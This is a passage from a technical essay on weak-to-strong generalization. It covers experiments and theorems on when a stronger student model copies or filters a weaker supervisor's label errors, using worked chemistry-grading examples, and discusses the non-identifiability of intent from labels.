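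To check, they ran an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were built on DINO models, which learn to represent images without ever seeing a label. The task was to name what an image shows. Burns and colleagues froze each DINO model and trained a linear layer on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images:

| Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
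|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat AlexNet, so a student doesn't need to have seen the task's answers in pretraining, which partly answers the objection. DINO had never seen a label, but it had learned from ordinary photographs, in which a dog and a teapot look different. It's less clear that a language model would represent something like "this plan has a flaw no expert would notice" as distinctly. The stronger student also left more of its gap unrecovered, 10.7 points against 3, so a better representation of the target didn't ensure that the student learned to use it from AlexNet's labels.

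### The trouble with preferences

Of these tasks, reward modelling most resembles how developers train chatbots, and it's where pointing worked worst. One possible reason is that the "correct" labels are themselves human choices. Whether a science answer is right is a matter of fact on which many texts agree, but a rater's preference between two decent replies depends on taste, the rater's instructions and how carefully they read. A pretrained model may have several concepts of a good reply that fit the raters' standard moderately well, but none that matches it exactly.

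The gains from finetuning on the conversations suggest that low salience was part of the problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, later reported much better results on a different preference dataset, with a half-billion-parameter model supervising a four-billion-parameter one. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. In five days, a team of nine Claude agents found a method that reached 0.97. The student evidently could learn nearly everything that correct labels would have taught it, so the earlier low figure was due more to the methods than to gaps in the student's knowledge.

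It is uncertain how far this holds beyond one dataset. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, and the better one worked on both mathematics and code. The other, which relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgments, worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those judgments were much weaker. This is what we would expect if labels point to what the student already knows. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They think this was because they elicited the model's initial preferences by asking for a single-letter choice between two replies, which gave too weak a signal to correct the labels.

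### An open replication, and what didn't help

OpenAI's largest models and its preference data were private, so outsiders couldn't repeat the original experiment exactly. EleutherAI ran a version with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The experiment used 25 datasets, mostly the same as in the original, and the student beat its supervisor on all 21 where there was a performance gap to recover. The basic effect therefore isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

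The team then tried several ways of making the student rely more on what it already knew. If labels only select a concept, this ought to help, and mostly it didn't:

- They had the trained student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, twice in a row. Performance did not improve consistently.
- They changed the loss function in three ways. The most promising was the auxiliary confidence loss from the original study, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was too small and uneven to rule out chance.
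- They fitted simple classifiers to the student's activations and used them to predict the answers directly, to replace the supervisor's labels, or to throw out the 10% of labels that the classifiers most disagreed with. On many datasets all three did worse than plain training, and only occasionally did they do better.

EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything these students know about the tasks. The students may instead have knowledge that a simple classifier on one layer can't extract, in which case the tools missed it. The team also warns that its results may not hold for larger models, where the confidence loss had worked much better.

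The relabelling experiment shows a risk in the whole approach. EleutherAI expects that after many rounds of relabelling, the student would drift towards whatever function is most salient to it, even one unrelated to the task. A student that relies on its own concepts corrects the supervisor's mistakes only when its most salient concept is the right one. The team concludes that someone still has to check the result against labels more reliable than the supervisor's.

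### When the labels teach something too

The strict view that labels only select from what the student already knows can't explain all of the gains, because the students that Goel and colleagues trained also learned some things from their supervisors that correct labels had not brought out. Before training, the students averaged 75.1% accuracy and their supervisors 79.2%. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students to 82.5%, and training on correct labels raised them to 86.3%. A model that combined all the correct answers of the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels would have reached 89.2%. Students also gained more on tasks where their mistakes had initially differed more from the supervisor's. This relationship was much weaker after Goel and colleagues controlled for differences in accuracy, but it didn't disappear.

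*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers a theory of this division of labour, in which pretraining supplies a skill that is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, and the supervisor's labels supply an easier, specialised one. The student ends up with some of both, although the supervisor never had the hard skill. Too much training on the labels can make the student forget the hard skill. This might be what happened to the chess students that ended up worse than they began.

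The grader's marks probably do more than point the chemistry student to what it already knows. The student may know more chemistry than the grader and still need the marks to learn how strict this exam is about units or rounding. But the marks also reflect the grader's bias towards long answers, so the student risks learning that bias along with the exam's standards.

### When copying is just as easy

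The second half of the view is that no equally available concept fits the wrong labels. Burns and colleagues tested this by making such a concept available. They added to every question a sentence in which somebody states the supervisor's answer and asks what the student thinks. The labels and the student's knowledge of the subject stayed the same, but the student could now match the labels perfectly by repeating the answer in the prompt.

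Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The students learned a rule that was easy to find and fitted every label, despite any advantage the correct answers had. The experiment is extreme, because real supervisors don't write their answers into the question, and a student that reads off an answer hasn't learned to predict the supervisor's habits. But it shows that knowing the task doesn't protect a student from copying. Much of the students' success in the ordinary experiments may have depended on how hard the supervisor's mistakes were to predict.

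## The case that a student copies only the errors it can represent

If copying depends on how hard the supervisor's mistakes are to predict, the same student might copy one mistake but not another. On the mathematical view, the student copies only errors it can represent, meaning errors that some setting of its weights would reproduce.

Suppose the chemistry grader gives numerical marks that depend on the quality of the chemistry, the length of the answer and the neatness of the handwriting. Suppose also that these three features are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A marking rule is then a list of three weights, and the average squared difference between the marks from two rules is the sum of the squared differences between their weights. The target is (1, 0, 0), because only the chemistry should count. The student reads typed transcripts, so it can use chemistry and length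 but not handwriting.

| Marking rule | Chemistry | Length | Handwriting | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grader A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Student trained by A | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Grader B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Student trained by B | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |

The graders are equally inaccurate, but the student has an error of 0.09 when trained on A's marks and 0.16 when trained on B's. It copies all of each grader's bias towards long answers and none of the bias towards neat handwriting. The same student would have no error if trained on correct marks, so its PGR is 0.64 with A and 0.36 with B.

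The split is clean only if the features are uncorrelated. If neat writers also tend to write more, with a correlation of 0.5, the student can use length as a stand-in for handwriting. A student trained by A would then give length a weight of 0.5, compared with A's 0.3. It would be more biased towards long answers than A, even though its overall error would be lower (0.25 against 0.37).

### The misfit bound

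Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this result. Let f be the target, g the supervisor's rule and h the rule the student learns, and let d(a, b) be the average squared difference between two rules. The theorem says that

d(h, f) ≤ d(g, f) − d(h, g)

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is the student's remaining disagreement with the supervisor. With grader A, the misfit is 0.16, all of it from handwriting, and the student's error is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

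The theorem makes three assumptions about the student and none about the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. The student must fit the supervisor's labels as closely as it can, it must be able to represent the target, and the set of rules it can represent must be convex. A set is convex if any blend of two rules in it, such as 30% of one plus 70% of the other, is also in it. For example, the set of all weighted sums of a fixed list of features is convex.

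The proof takes four steps:

1. Start at the student's rule h and move a small fraction λ of the way towards the target, to h + λ(f − h). The student could represent this rule too, because the set is convex.
2. The new rule can't be closer to g than h is, because h is already the closest. Writing E for the average over items and expanding the square gives 2λ·E[(f − h)(h − g)] + λ²·d(h, f) ≥ 0.
3. Divide by λ and let λ shrink to zero. The second term disappears, which leaves E[(f − h)(h − g)] ≥ 0.
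4. Write f − g as (f − h) + (h − g), square it and take the average. This gives d(g, f) = d(h, f) + d(h, g) + 2E[(f − h)(h − g)]. The last term isn't negative, so d(g, f) is at least d(h, f) + d(h, g), which rearranges to the theorem.

Geometrically, the supervisor's rule is a point outside a region that contains the target, and the student moves to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. The three points form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a step towards the target would also bring the student closer to the supervisor. Pythagoras's theorem then becomes an inequality, and the squared distance from supervisor to target is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. For weighted sums of features, the region is flat and the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the student's gain equals the misfit.

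Burns and colleagues noticed that students who disagreed more with their supervisors also gained more, and the theorem gives a reason. But disagreement helps only if the student can represent the target. Suppose the exam board does want to reward neat handwriting, making the target (1, 0, 0.5), and a grader with the same errors as A uses (1, 0.3, 0.9). The student still learns (1, 0.3, 0). Its misfit is now 0.81, but its error is 0.34, worse than the grader's 0.25. Li and Cai show that for a student of this kind to beat its supervisor, the error it filters out must be larger than the part of the target it can't represent.

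### How well the bound describes trained networks

Charikar and colleagues first tested the bound on artificial tasks, using a two-layer network as the supervisor and an eight-layer network as the student. They pretrained both on ten tasks, then had the supervisor label data for 100 new ones. The student's gain in accuracy on the new tasks almost exactly equaled the misfit. When they swapped the roles, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead. The same thing happened when they kept the original roles but pretrained on only five tasks with 250 examples each, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one. In this theory, a student is "strong" if its features suit the task, and a larger model's features don't always do so.

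They also predicted properties of molecules, such as solubility, with a 12-layer student and much smaller supervisors. Again, gain and misfit were close. On one of the three datasets, which measures how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the student with the smallest difference between the supervisor's error and the misfit was also the best of the eight. But every student's error was larger than this difference. For the best student, the difference was about 0.90 and the error about 1.07.

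The exact theorem's assumptions hold only approximately in practice. A second theorem covers a student that can get within a distance ε of the target and trains on a limited number of labels. It adds error terms to the guarantee, one of which grows with the square root of ε. When ε is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, so even a small gap in what the student can represent may weaken the guarantee considerably.

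### From squared error to right and wrong answers

In most of the experiments with language models, the model chooses an answer, and training usually minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the student gives the label a low probability. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the theorem to this case in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. They measure misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities is from another and changes with the order of the two sets.

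Their proof needs the opposite order from standard training, which mainly penalises a student for giving little probability to an answer the supervisor thinks likely, whereas the version in the proof mainly penalises it for giving substantial probability to an answer the supervisor thinks almost impossible. The proof also needs the set of possible students to be convex, but a blend of two ordinary probability classifiers usually isn't a classifier of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a blend of k classifiers, with an error term that vanishes as k grows. With k around 100, the gain matched the misfit well on artificial, language and image data. The result supports the geometric idea, but for a training method that Burns and colleagues didn't use. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the requirements that the set be convex and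 contain the target, but its bound then has an extra term that convexity would have made harmless.

Even the extended theorem is about the quality of the student's probabilities, not its accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, the student's gain in accuracy over its supervisor equals the share of questions on which they disagree minus twice the share that only the student gets wrong. In the earlier 100-item example, that is 15.5 − 2 × 3.5 = 8.5 points. The gain therefore equals the disagreement only if the student correctly answers every question the supervisor got right.

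### Errors that look random to the student

The student has to average out any label errors it can't represent, as it would random noise, and this takes data. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) gives the example of identifying a car's make from a photograph. The supervisor uses the car's complicated overall design, while the student uses the simpler logo. Because the supervisor learned from a limited number of noisy examples, it wrongly associates some designs with certain makes. These mistakes depend on the design and are almost unrelated to the logo, so they are close to random for the student, and the damage they cause is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels.

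A supervisor's errors depend on the content of each item, but that doesn't always make them learnable, because the student may not be using the relevant part of that content. More labels then help the student ignore these errors instead of copying them. This result covers mistakes that came from noise in the supervisor's own training, though. If a supervisor consistently misjudged a particular logo, the student would learn the mistake.

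### When copying one mistake spoils other answers

In the cases so far, the student dropped an error because it couldn't detect the feature behind it. A student can also be unable to copy an error because it has to treat similar items alike. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with a crude supervisor for film reviews. The supervisor labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label.

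This supervisor would label "I expected something horrible and loved every minute" as negative. A student that only counts words can copy the rule exactly by giving weight only to the supervisor's two words. It then repeats every mistake and is no use on reviews that contain neither word. Another student might give the same answer to a review and all its paraphrases, such as "I expected the worst, but it was incredible", which the supervisor correctly labels positive. If the mislabelled review has three correctly labelled paraphrases, this student can match either the one wrong label or the three right ones, so fitting the labels as closely as possible favours the correct answer.

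Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a student can do better than its labels. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the supervisor on items the supervisor labelled. In coverage expansion, it also does well on items the supervisor left unlabelled. Both rely on expansion, a property of the data that formalizes the idea that badly labelled items have enough well-labelled neighbours. Neighbours are similar items, such as paraphrases. Two sets of items have expansion with factor c if, for every large enough group in one set, the group's neighbours make up a share of the other set that is more than c times the group's share of its own. With c = 0.8, for example, any half of the correctly labelled reviews would have neighbours among more than 40% of the mislabelled ones. The theorem requires this only for groups that the student's possible rules can pick out.

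Let α be the supervisor's error rate on the labelled items of one class, such as reviews that are really positive. A student is robust on an item if it gives the same answer to all the item's neighbours. The bound on the student's error rate in that class is

student's error ≤ disagreement with the supervisor + α(1 − 1.5c) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × share of non-robust items

The theorem applies if the supervisor is wrong on less than half of the class, expansion holds for groups above a certain size, and disagreement and non-robust items together stay below a limit. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of items, c is 0.8, and a fully robust student disagrees with the supervisor on 15%. The student's error is then at most 0.15 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.11. Without expansion, c would be zero and the bound would be 0.35, so the student could be worse than its supervisor. Under the same conditions, the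 student can't copy the supervisor perfectly, because it would have to treat too many similar reviews differently. Another version of the theorem allows a student that gives an item the same label as most of its neighbours, rather than all of them.

Disagreement raises the limit in the expansion bound but lowers it in the misfit bound. The bounds differ because Charikar and colleagues' misfit bound applies to a student that already fits the labels as well as it can, so any remaining disagreement measures what it could not copy. The expansion bound also covers badly trained students, which may disagree with the supervisor only because they have learned little.

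Lang and colleagues tested the theory on reviews from the film site IMDb. Their student was a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. They used language models to write paraphrases and then measured expansion. The student's errors below are the worst of five training runs.

| Labelled reviews | Measured expansion | Supervisor's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
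|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really negative | 0.848 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Really positive | 0.497 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes where expansion was high, but none on balance where it was low. On the reviews the supervisor hadn't labelled, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, much better than guessing. These results cover only two classes in one dataset. Part of the contrast may come from a general lean towards "negative", which would also make the student better on negative reviews and worse on positive ones. The expansion figures are estimates, because nobody has an efficient way to find the group with the fewest neighbours.

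Whether the student copies the chemistry grader's bias depends on which answers it treats as similar. A long wrong answer and a short summary of it contain the same chemistry, but the grader would fail the summary. If the student had to give both the same mark, copying the bias would make it disagree with the grader on the summaries. But if the student also takes length into account, the nearest neighbours of a long wrong answer are other long wrong answers, which the grader also passed. The student can then copy the bias and still match the grader's marks on other answers.

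### A student with no advantage over its supervisor

In these examples the student had different or better features than its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from September 2026, shows that this difference isn't necessary. In the paper, the supervisor and student use the same features and training rule, which is to fit all the labels perfectly with the smallest possible weights. The supervisor learns from noisy labels, and the student learns from the supervisor's answers on new items.

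Suppose the supervisor's rule has 400 weights. With at least 400 labels, the student can work out all of them and copy the supervisor exactly. With 100 labels, it has 100 equations for 400 unknowns, so it recovers only part of the rule and tends to keep the directions in which items vary most. If error makes up more of the supervisor's rule in the low-variation directions, the student loses a larger share of the error than of the useful signal. If items vary equally in all directions, signal and error shrink by the same factor and the student doesn't improve on its supervisor.

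In one simulation with 400 weights, a supervisor learned from 200 examples and then labelled data for students. The students did worse than the supervisor with fewer than about 17 labels and better with more, but their advantage faded towards zero near 400 labels. When the variation was concentrated in fewer directions, students needed about 38 labels to beat the supervisor. When the supervisor's training data was noisier, students beat it in two separate ranges, below about three labels and above about 29.

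The paper also considers students and supervisors that each have their own random features. In that setting, a student had to have more features than its supervisor to beat it, and having more wasn't enough by itself. The student needs no such advantage when the two share features, and there it acts much like a smoothed version of a supervisor that has fitted noise. This is an improvement, but it wouldn't remove a consistent preference for long answers, because length would be one of the directions in which answers vary a lot.

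### How large the improvement can be

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, October 2026) calculates how much a student can gain in a random-feature network, a two-layer network in which the first layer is random and fixed and training adjusts only the second. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and has learned as much from correct labels as its size allows. The student has infinitely many neurons and learns only from the supervisor.

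For simple targets, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, if the supervisor's error is 0.01, the student's is about 0.0001, ignoring constant factors. Oliveira and Paquette show that, within their approximation, no student trained this way can do better than the square.

This student is wide enough to represent all of its supervisor's errors. It avoids most of them because it learns broad patterns long before fine ones, and the supervisor's errors are mainly in fine patterns, near the limit of what the supervisor's neurons can capture. The result depends on stopping training early, because a fully trained student reproduces the supervisor.

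It has other limits. A "simple" target here is one with a single level of detail. If the target combines a strong coarse pattern with a weak fine one, the student may already be copying errors in the coarse pattern by the time it learns the fine one. In Oliveira and Paquette's example, the student's error scales as the supervisor's error to the power of 5/3 instead of 2, so a supervisor error of 0.001 gives a student error of about 0.00001 instead of 0.000001. If part of the target is too fine for the supervisor to represent at all, the student can at best reduce the error by a constant factor, because the missing part is never in the labels. The formulas for this kind of network also rest on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette checked in simulations but did not prove.

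Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, find a similar division in linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most neural-network training. The student copies the supervisor along the directions it learns and filters out noise in the rest, but gaps in the supervisor's features still limit its performance. In both papers, the student removes the supervisor's accidental errors but can't fill in what the supervisor lacked. A pretrained language model might fill some of those gaps from its own knowledge, but these students have no such knowledge because all their trainable weights start at zero.

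### Evidence from language models

If students filter out errors that are foreign to them, they should gain more from supervisors that err differently. Goel and colleagues tested something close to this with the pairs of language models described earlier. They measured how alike each supervisor and student were before the student trained on the supervisor's labels, using a score that corrects for chance:

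similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them if their mistakes were independent. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The score Goel and colleagues used also accounts for how much probability each model gives to each option.

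The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or about 72% of the variation in how much students gained. After controlling for the accuracy gap between student and supervisor, it was −0.35, or about 12% of the remaining variation. The control matters because a student that starts well behind its supervisor has more room to improve and also tends to be less similar to it.

This fits the mathematical view without confirming it. The score reflects the mistakes a student initially makes, whereas the theory is about the mistakes it could learn to make. A student with no bias towards long answers may still be able to acquire one. Dissimilar supervisors also supply correct answers that the student lacks, and a correlation between similarity and gain can't separate this benefit from filtering. Goel and colleagues say they haven't established causation. To do so, they would need a way to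 make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

They also found that among 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. This trend would make filtering less useful, because when the supervisor and the student already share a mistake, training on the supervisor's labels does not correct it.

### A student that can represent more can inherit more

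In the chemistry example, the student could not learn the bias towards neat handwriting because it read transcripts. If it read scans of the original pages instead, it could represent all three features, and with enough marks it would learn (1, 0.3, 0.4) from grader A and inherit the full error of 0.25. Being able to represent handwriting would make the student more capable in general but worse at this task. In the linear version of the theory, once a student can represent the target and has plenty of labels, adding a feature either increases its inherited error or leaves it unchanged.

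The ideal student would therefore be able to represent the target but none of the supervisor's errors. Large language models do not fit the second condition well. A model that can judge chemistry can also tell how long an answer is, so it can easily represent the grader's bias. *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on learning which of a supervisor's labels to trust, gives a similar summary of recent theory: students inherit systematic errors unless the structure of the data makes correction possible. If a student can represent nearly everything, copying only the errors it can represent means copying nearly all of them. It may still avoid some errors because it learns some patterns sooner than others during training, as the infinitely wide student does, or because pretraining has made the target more salient than the error.

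It's also unclear how much of the mathematics applies to finetuned language models. Most of these results assume that training only reweights the student's fixed features, but finetuning usually changes the features too. A student might start with no convenient way to represent a grader's habit and develop one during training, so it could learn to copy an error it would at first have filtered out. A blend of two finetuned networks also isn't generally a network of the same size, so the set of possible students isn't convex. Li and Cai note that their exact split between inherited and filtered error depends on linearity, which nonlinear finetuning breaks.

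Some evidence supports the theory. Charikar and colleagues saw roughly the same relationship between gain and misfit in a few experiments with non-convex sets. Wu and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that finetuning a language model behaves approximately like linear regression on fixed features. But that approximation has one feature for each weight that training adjusts, so a model with billions of adjustable weights could represent a vast number of errors. The approximation therefore makes the mathematics more relevant to language models, but gives little reason to expect the student to avoid copying its supervisor's errors.

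Even where the theory applies, it is easier to use for explaining a result than for predicting one. Separating the part of a supervisor's error that the student will inherit from the part it will filter out requires knowing the target, and Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data can't in general supply that missing information.

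## The case that labels alone cannot reveal intent

More labels from the same supervisor would not supply the missing information either. A grader who passes long wrong answers on a chemistry exam is biased if the exam board wants only correct chemistry, but has applied the rule perfectly if the board also wants to reward long, serious attempts. The marks would be identical in both cases, so a student model could train on a million of them, predict the next one without fail, and still have no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

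Any set of labels is consistent with more than one target. The supervisor's label g(x) is the target f(x) plus an error, but any other target f′(x) plus the error g(x) − f′(x) gives exactly the same label. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Different explanations produce the same data, so no amount of that data can separate them. To recover the target from the labels, a student needs an error model, which is an assumption or estimate of how the labels differ from the target.

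Treating the errors as a matter of chance doesn't help. Liu (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, gives an example in which a supervisor labels a certain kind of item positive 70% of the time. At least two explanations fit:

| | Really positive | Positives labelled negative | Negatives labelled positive | Total labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 100% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
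| Explanation 2 | 70% | 10% | 23.3% | 70% |

Every negative label is a mistake under explanation 1, but about three quarters of them are correct under explanation 2. Anyone who knows the supervisor's error rates can recover the target from the labels, according to *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021). If the error rates and the target are both unknown, more data makes the student better at predicting the supervisor's labels but doesn't guarantee that it gets closer to the target.

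Even Angluin and Laird's method for random errors relies on an error model, because it assumes fewer than half of the labels are wrong. If 70% of yes-or-no labels were wrong at random, the best-fitting rule would be the opposite of the target.

### A complete record of someone's choices

The best-known versions of this argument are about a person's goals, which are much broader than a marking rule, but the structure is the same. An observer sees the actions of a person who makes mistakes and wants to know what that person was trying to do.

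In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano gives the observer unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because real observers have limited data and computing power, but he considers even this version far from solved.

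With the full table, the observer can already predict the person perfectly. Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but here that can only produce an exact imitation of the person. To do better than the person, the observer must know which choices were mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

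He also doubts that anyone can easily write a model of human error. Existing error models were simple, such as random noise or random choices that favour better options, but people make systematic mistakes. A full model of human error might be as hard to write as a full model of human behaviour. Researchers can't train one in the usual way, because predictive accuracy doesn't distinguish the good part of a decision from the bad part.

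Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people act fairly rationally and a simple error model is about right. He doesn't expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company. Marking a chemistry exam is probably closer to driving, so his argument is less worrying for many ordinary labelling tasks than for the broad judgments he had in mind.

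*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together from their movements around a small grid. It can do this because it assumes that the bias takes a particular form, hyperbolic discounting, in which people overvalue immediate rewards and later act against their own plans. When the movements leave the person's preferences unclear, the method returns several explanations with a probability for each.

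### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this doesn't work. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, mistakes included. The observer knows the person's entire behaviour π and looks for a pair with p(R) = π. The argument has four steps:

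1. Every reward function fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any goal.
2. No pair that fits can be much simpler than π. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates an object. A program that generates p and R can also generate π, by running p on R, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
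3. Three absurd pairs are almost as simple as π. In one, the person values nothing and acts out π by rote. In another, the person values exactly the actions in π and always chooses the best one. In the last, the person dislikes exactly those actions and always chooses the worst one. Each pair needs only π and a few extra lines of program, so all three are among the simplest explanations.
4. Every explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. Let −p be the planner that does with any goal what p would do with the opposite goal. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, and the two minus signs add very little to the program.

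So a preference for simple explanations can't distinguish a person's goal from its exact opposite. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair of planner p and reward R had the shortest program. The result therefore covers only languages that can express operations such as "run p on R" briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the true pair would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

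Opposite goals can sometimes plausibly explain the same action. In one poker example, Alice holds a hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She might want the money and be relying on the low odds that he has the pair, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has it. Examining how Alice reaches her decision might show which goal she has, provided the observer can tell what each part of her reasoning refers to.

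The proof also applies to labels if π is the grader's marks, R is the target, and p is the way the grader turns the target into marks. The person who values exactly what they do then corresponds to a grader whose every mark is correct by definition. So one of the simplest explanations of the labels is that the target is g, the grader's marks themselves, which is what a perfect imitator predicts.

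Simplicity can still be useful in practice. The proof assumes that the observer knows all of π, whereas a real student sees a limited number of marks. If "pass correct chemistry" is simpler than "pass correct chemistry and anything long", a student with few examples of long wrong answers may settle on the simpler rule. But it would settle on the same rule even if the exam board wanted to reward length.

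### The same labels in two different worlds

Li and Cai show that this ambiguity can change a practical decision, namely whether to train a student on a supervisor's labels or use the supervisor directly. In their example, each item has three features, u, z and v. Each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The student can use u and z but not v. There are two supervisors, whose labels are

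- supervisor 1: 2u + z + v
- supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

A student trained on supervisor 1 drops the feature it can't use and learns 2u + z. The target is ½u + v in world A and −½u − v in world B. The average squared error is again the sum of the squared differences between the weights.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Error of supervisor 1 | 1.5² + 1² + 0² = 3.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 |
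| Error of the student trained on supervisor 1 | 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25 |
| Effect of training | error rises by 1 | error falls by 3 |

In world A, supervisor 1 gives v the right weight, so the student loses something useful by dropping it. In world B, supervisor 1 gives v a weight of 1 when it should be −1, so dropping v halves the error. For supervisor 2, dropping v helps in world A and hurts in world B.

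Unlabelled items can't show which world is the real one, because the items, both supervisors' labels and both trained students are the same in each. Writing s for the student's rule and E for the average over items, the change in squared error is

E[s²] − E[g²] + 2E[f(g − s)]

For supervisor 1 this is 5 − 6 + 2E[fv], or 2E[fv] − 1. Anyone with enough unlabelled items can calculate the 5 and the 6. E[fv], the average of the target multiplied by v, is +1 in world A and −1 in world B. It depends on the target, so even unlimited unlabelled data can't reveal it. Li and Cai prove that, without correct labels, any method of guessing whether training helps has at least a 50% chance of being wrong in one of the two worlds.

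A few clean labels, or labels known to be correct, can show which world is the actual one. Each gives the value of f for an item, which can be multiplied by the item's v. In world A the product is always 0.5 or 1.5, and in world B it is −0.5 or −1.5. If these are the only two possible worlds, one clean label is enough. If the target could be something else, one has to estimate the average product. In world A the products have a standard deviation of 0.5, so an average over 25 random clean labels is typically off by about 0.1. The estimated change in error is then off by about 0.2, which is small compared with the actual rise of 1.

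In general, the number of clean labels needed for this one decision grows if the labels are noisy or training makes little difference, but not with the number of features the student uses. The decision needs fewer clean labels than identifying the target because it is a much narrower question. Even deciding how to combine the two supervisors requires a different average, E[fu]. The best mixture gives supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B. Without clean labels, an equal mixture is a sensible compromise, because its squared error is only 0.25 above that of the best mixture in either world. Using the best mixture for the wrong world would raise the squared error by 1 instead.

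### Which intent the labels should reveal

Even a clean label is correct only relative to some idea of what the supervisor intended. Their intent can be the answer they meant to give on the item being labeled, the rule they would state, or the judgment they would reach on reflection.

An exam question about the energy released by burning a fuel might give one mark each for a sound method, the right number and the right unit. One answer has the right number but no unit, and its method contains two mistakes that cancel out. The grader reads fast, sees the right number and decides to give full marks, but types a 2 instead of a 3.

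| | Mark out of 3 |
|---|---|
| The label in the dataset | 2 |
| What the grader meant to give | 3 |
| What the grader's stated rule gives | 1 |
| What the grader would give on reflection | 0 |

The last row assumes that the grader, after noticing the two mistakes, would decide on reflection that a number reached by luck deserves no credit. A student that corrects only typing errors would predict 3, one that has learned the marking rule would predict 1, and one that has learned the grader's considered judgment would predict 0. Each has learned what the grader intended in some sense, but a test that treats one of these marks as correct counts the other two students as wrong. In the earlier examples, the target was the rule the grader was trying to apply, so the correct mark here would be 1.

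The three also differ in how one could discover them. Asking the grader to mark the answer again would probably reveal the typing slip. One could ask the grader to state the rule, although people often can't state everything they take into account. There may be no single judgment that the grader would reach on reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side, and other experiments in which the order of questions changed people's answers about their own values. If a grader's considered mark depends on which argument they hear first, there may be no fact for the labels to reveal. Christiano raises a similar possibility about goals, that the eventual answer from cognitive science might be "Your question wasn't well defined."

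### What a student's prior would have to contain

The argument leaves open whether a student will copy its supervisor, but it implies that if the student learns the target, the labels can't be the only reason. For a language model, pretraining is an obvious candidate for the other reason. A model trained on a lot of text about chemistry exams and hurried graders may assign a much higher probability to graders being biased towards length than to a rule that rewards length.

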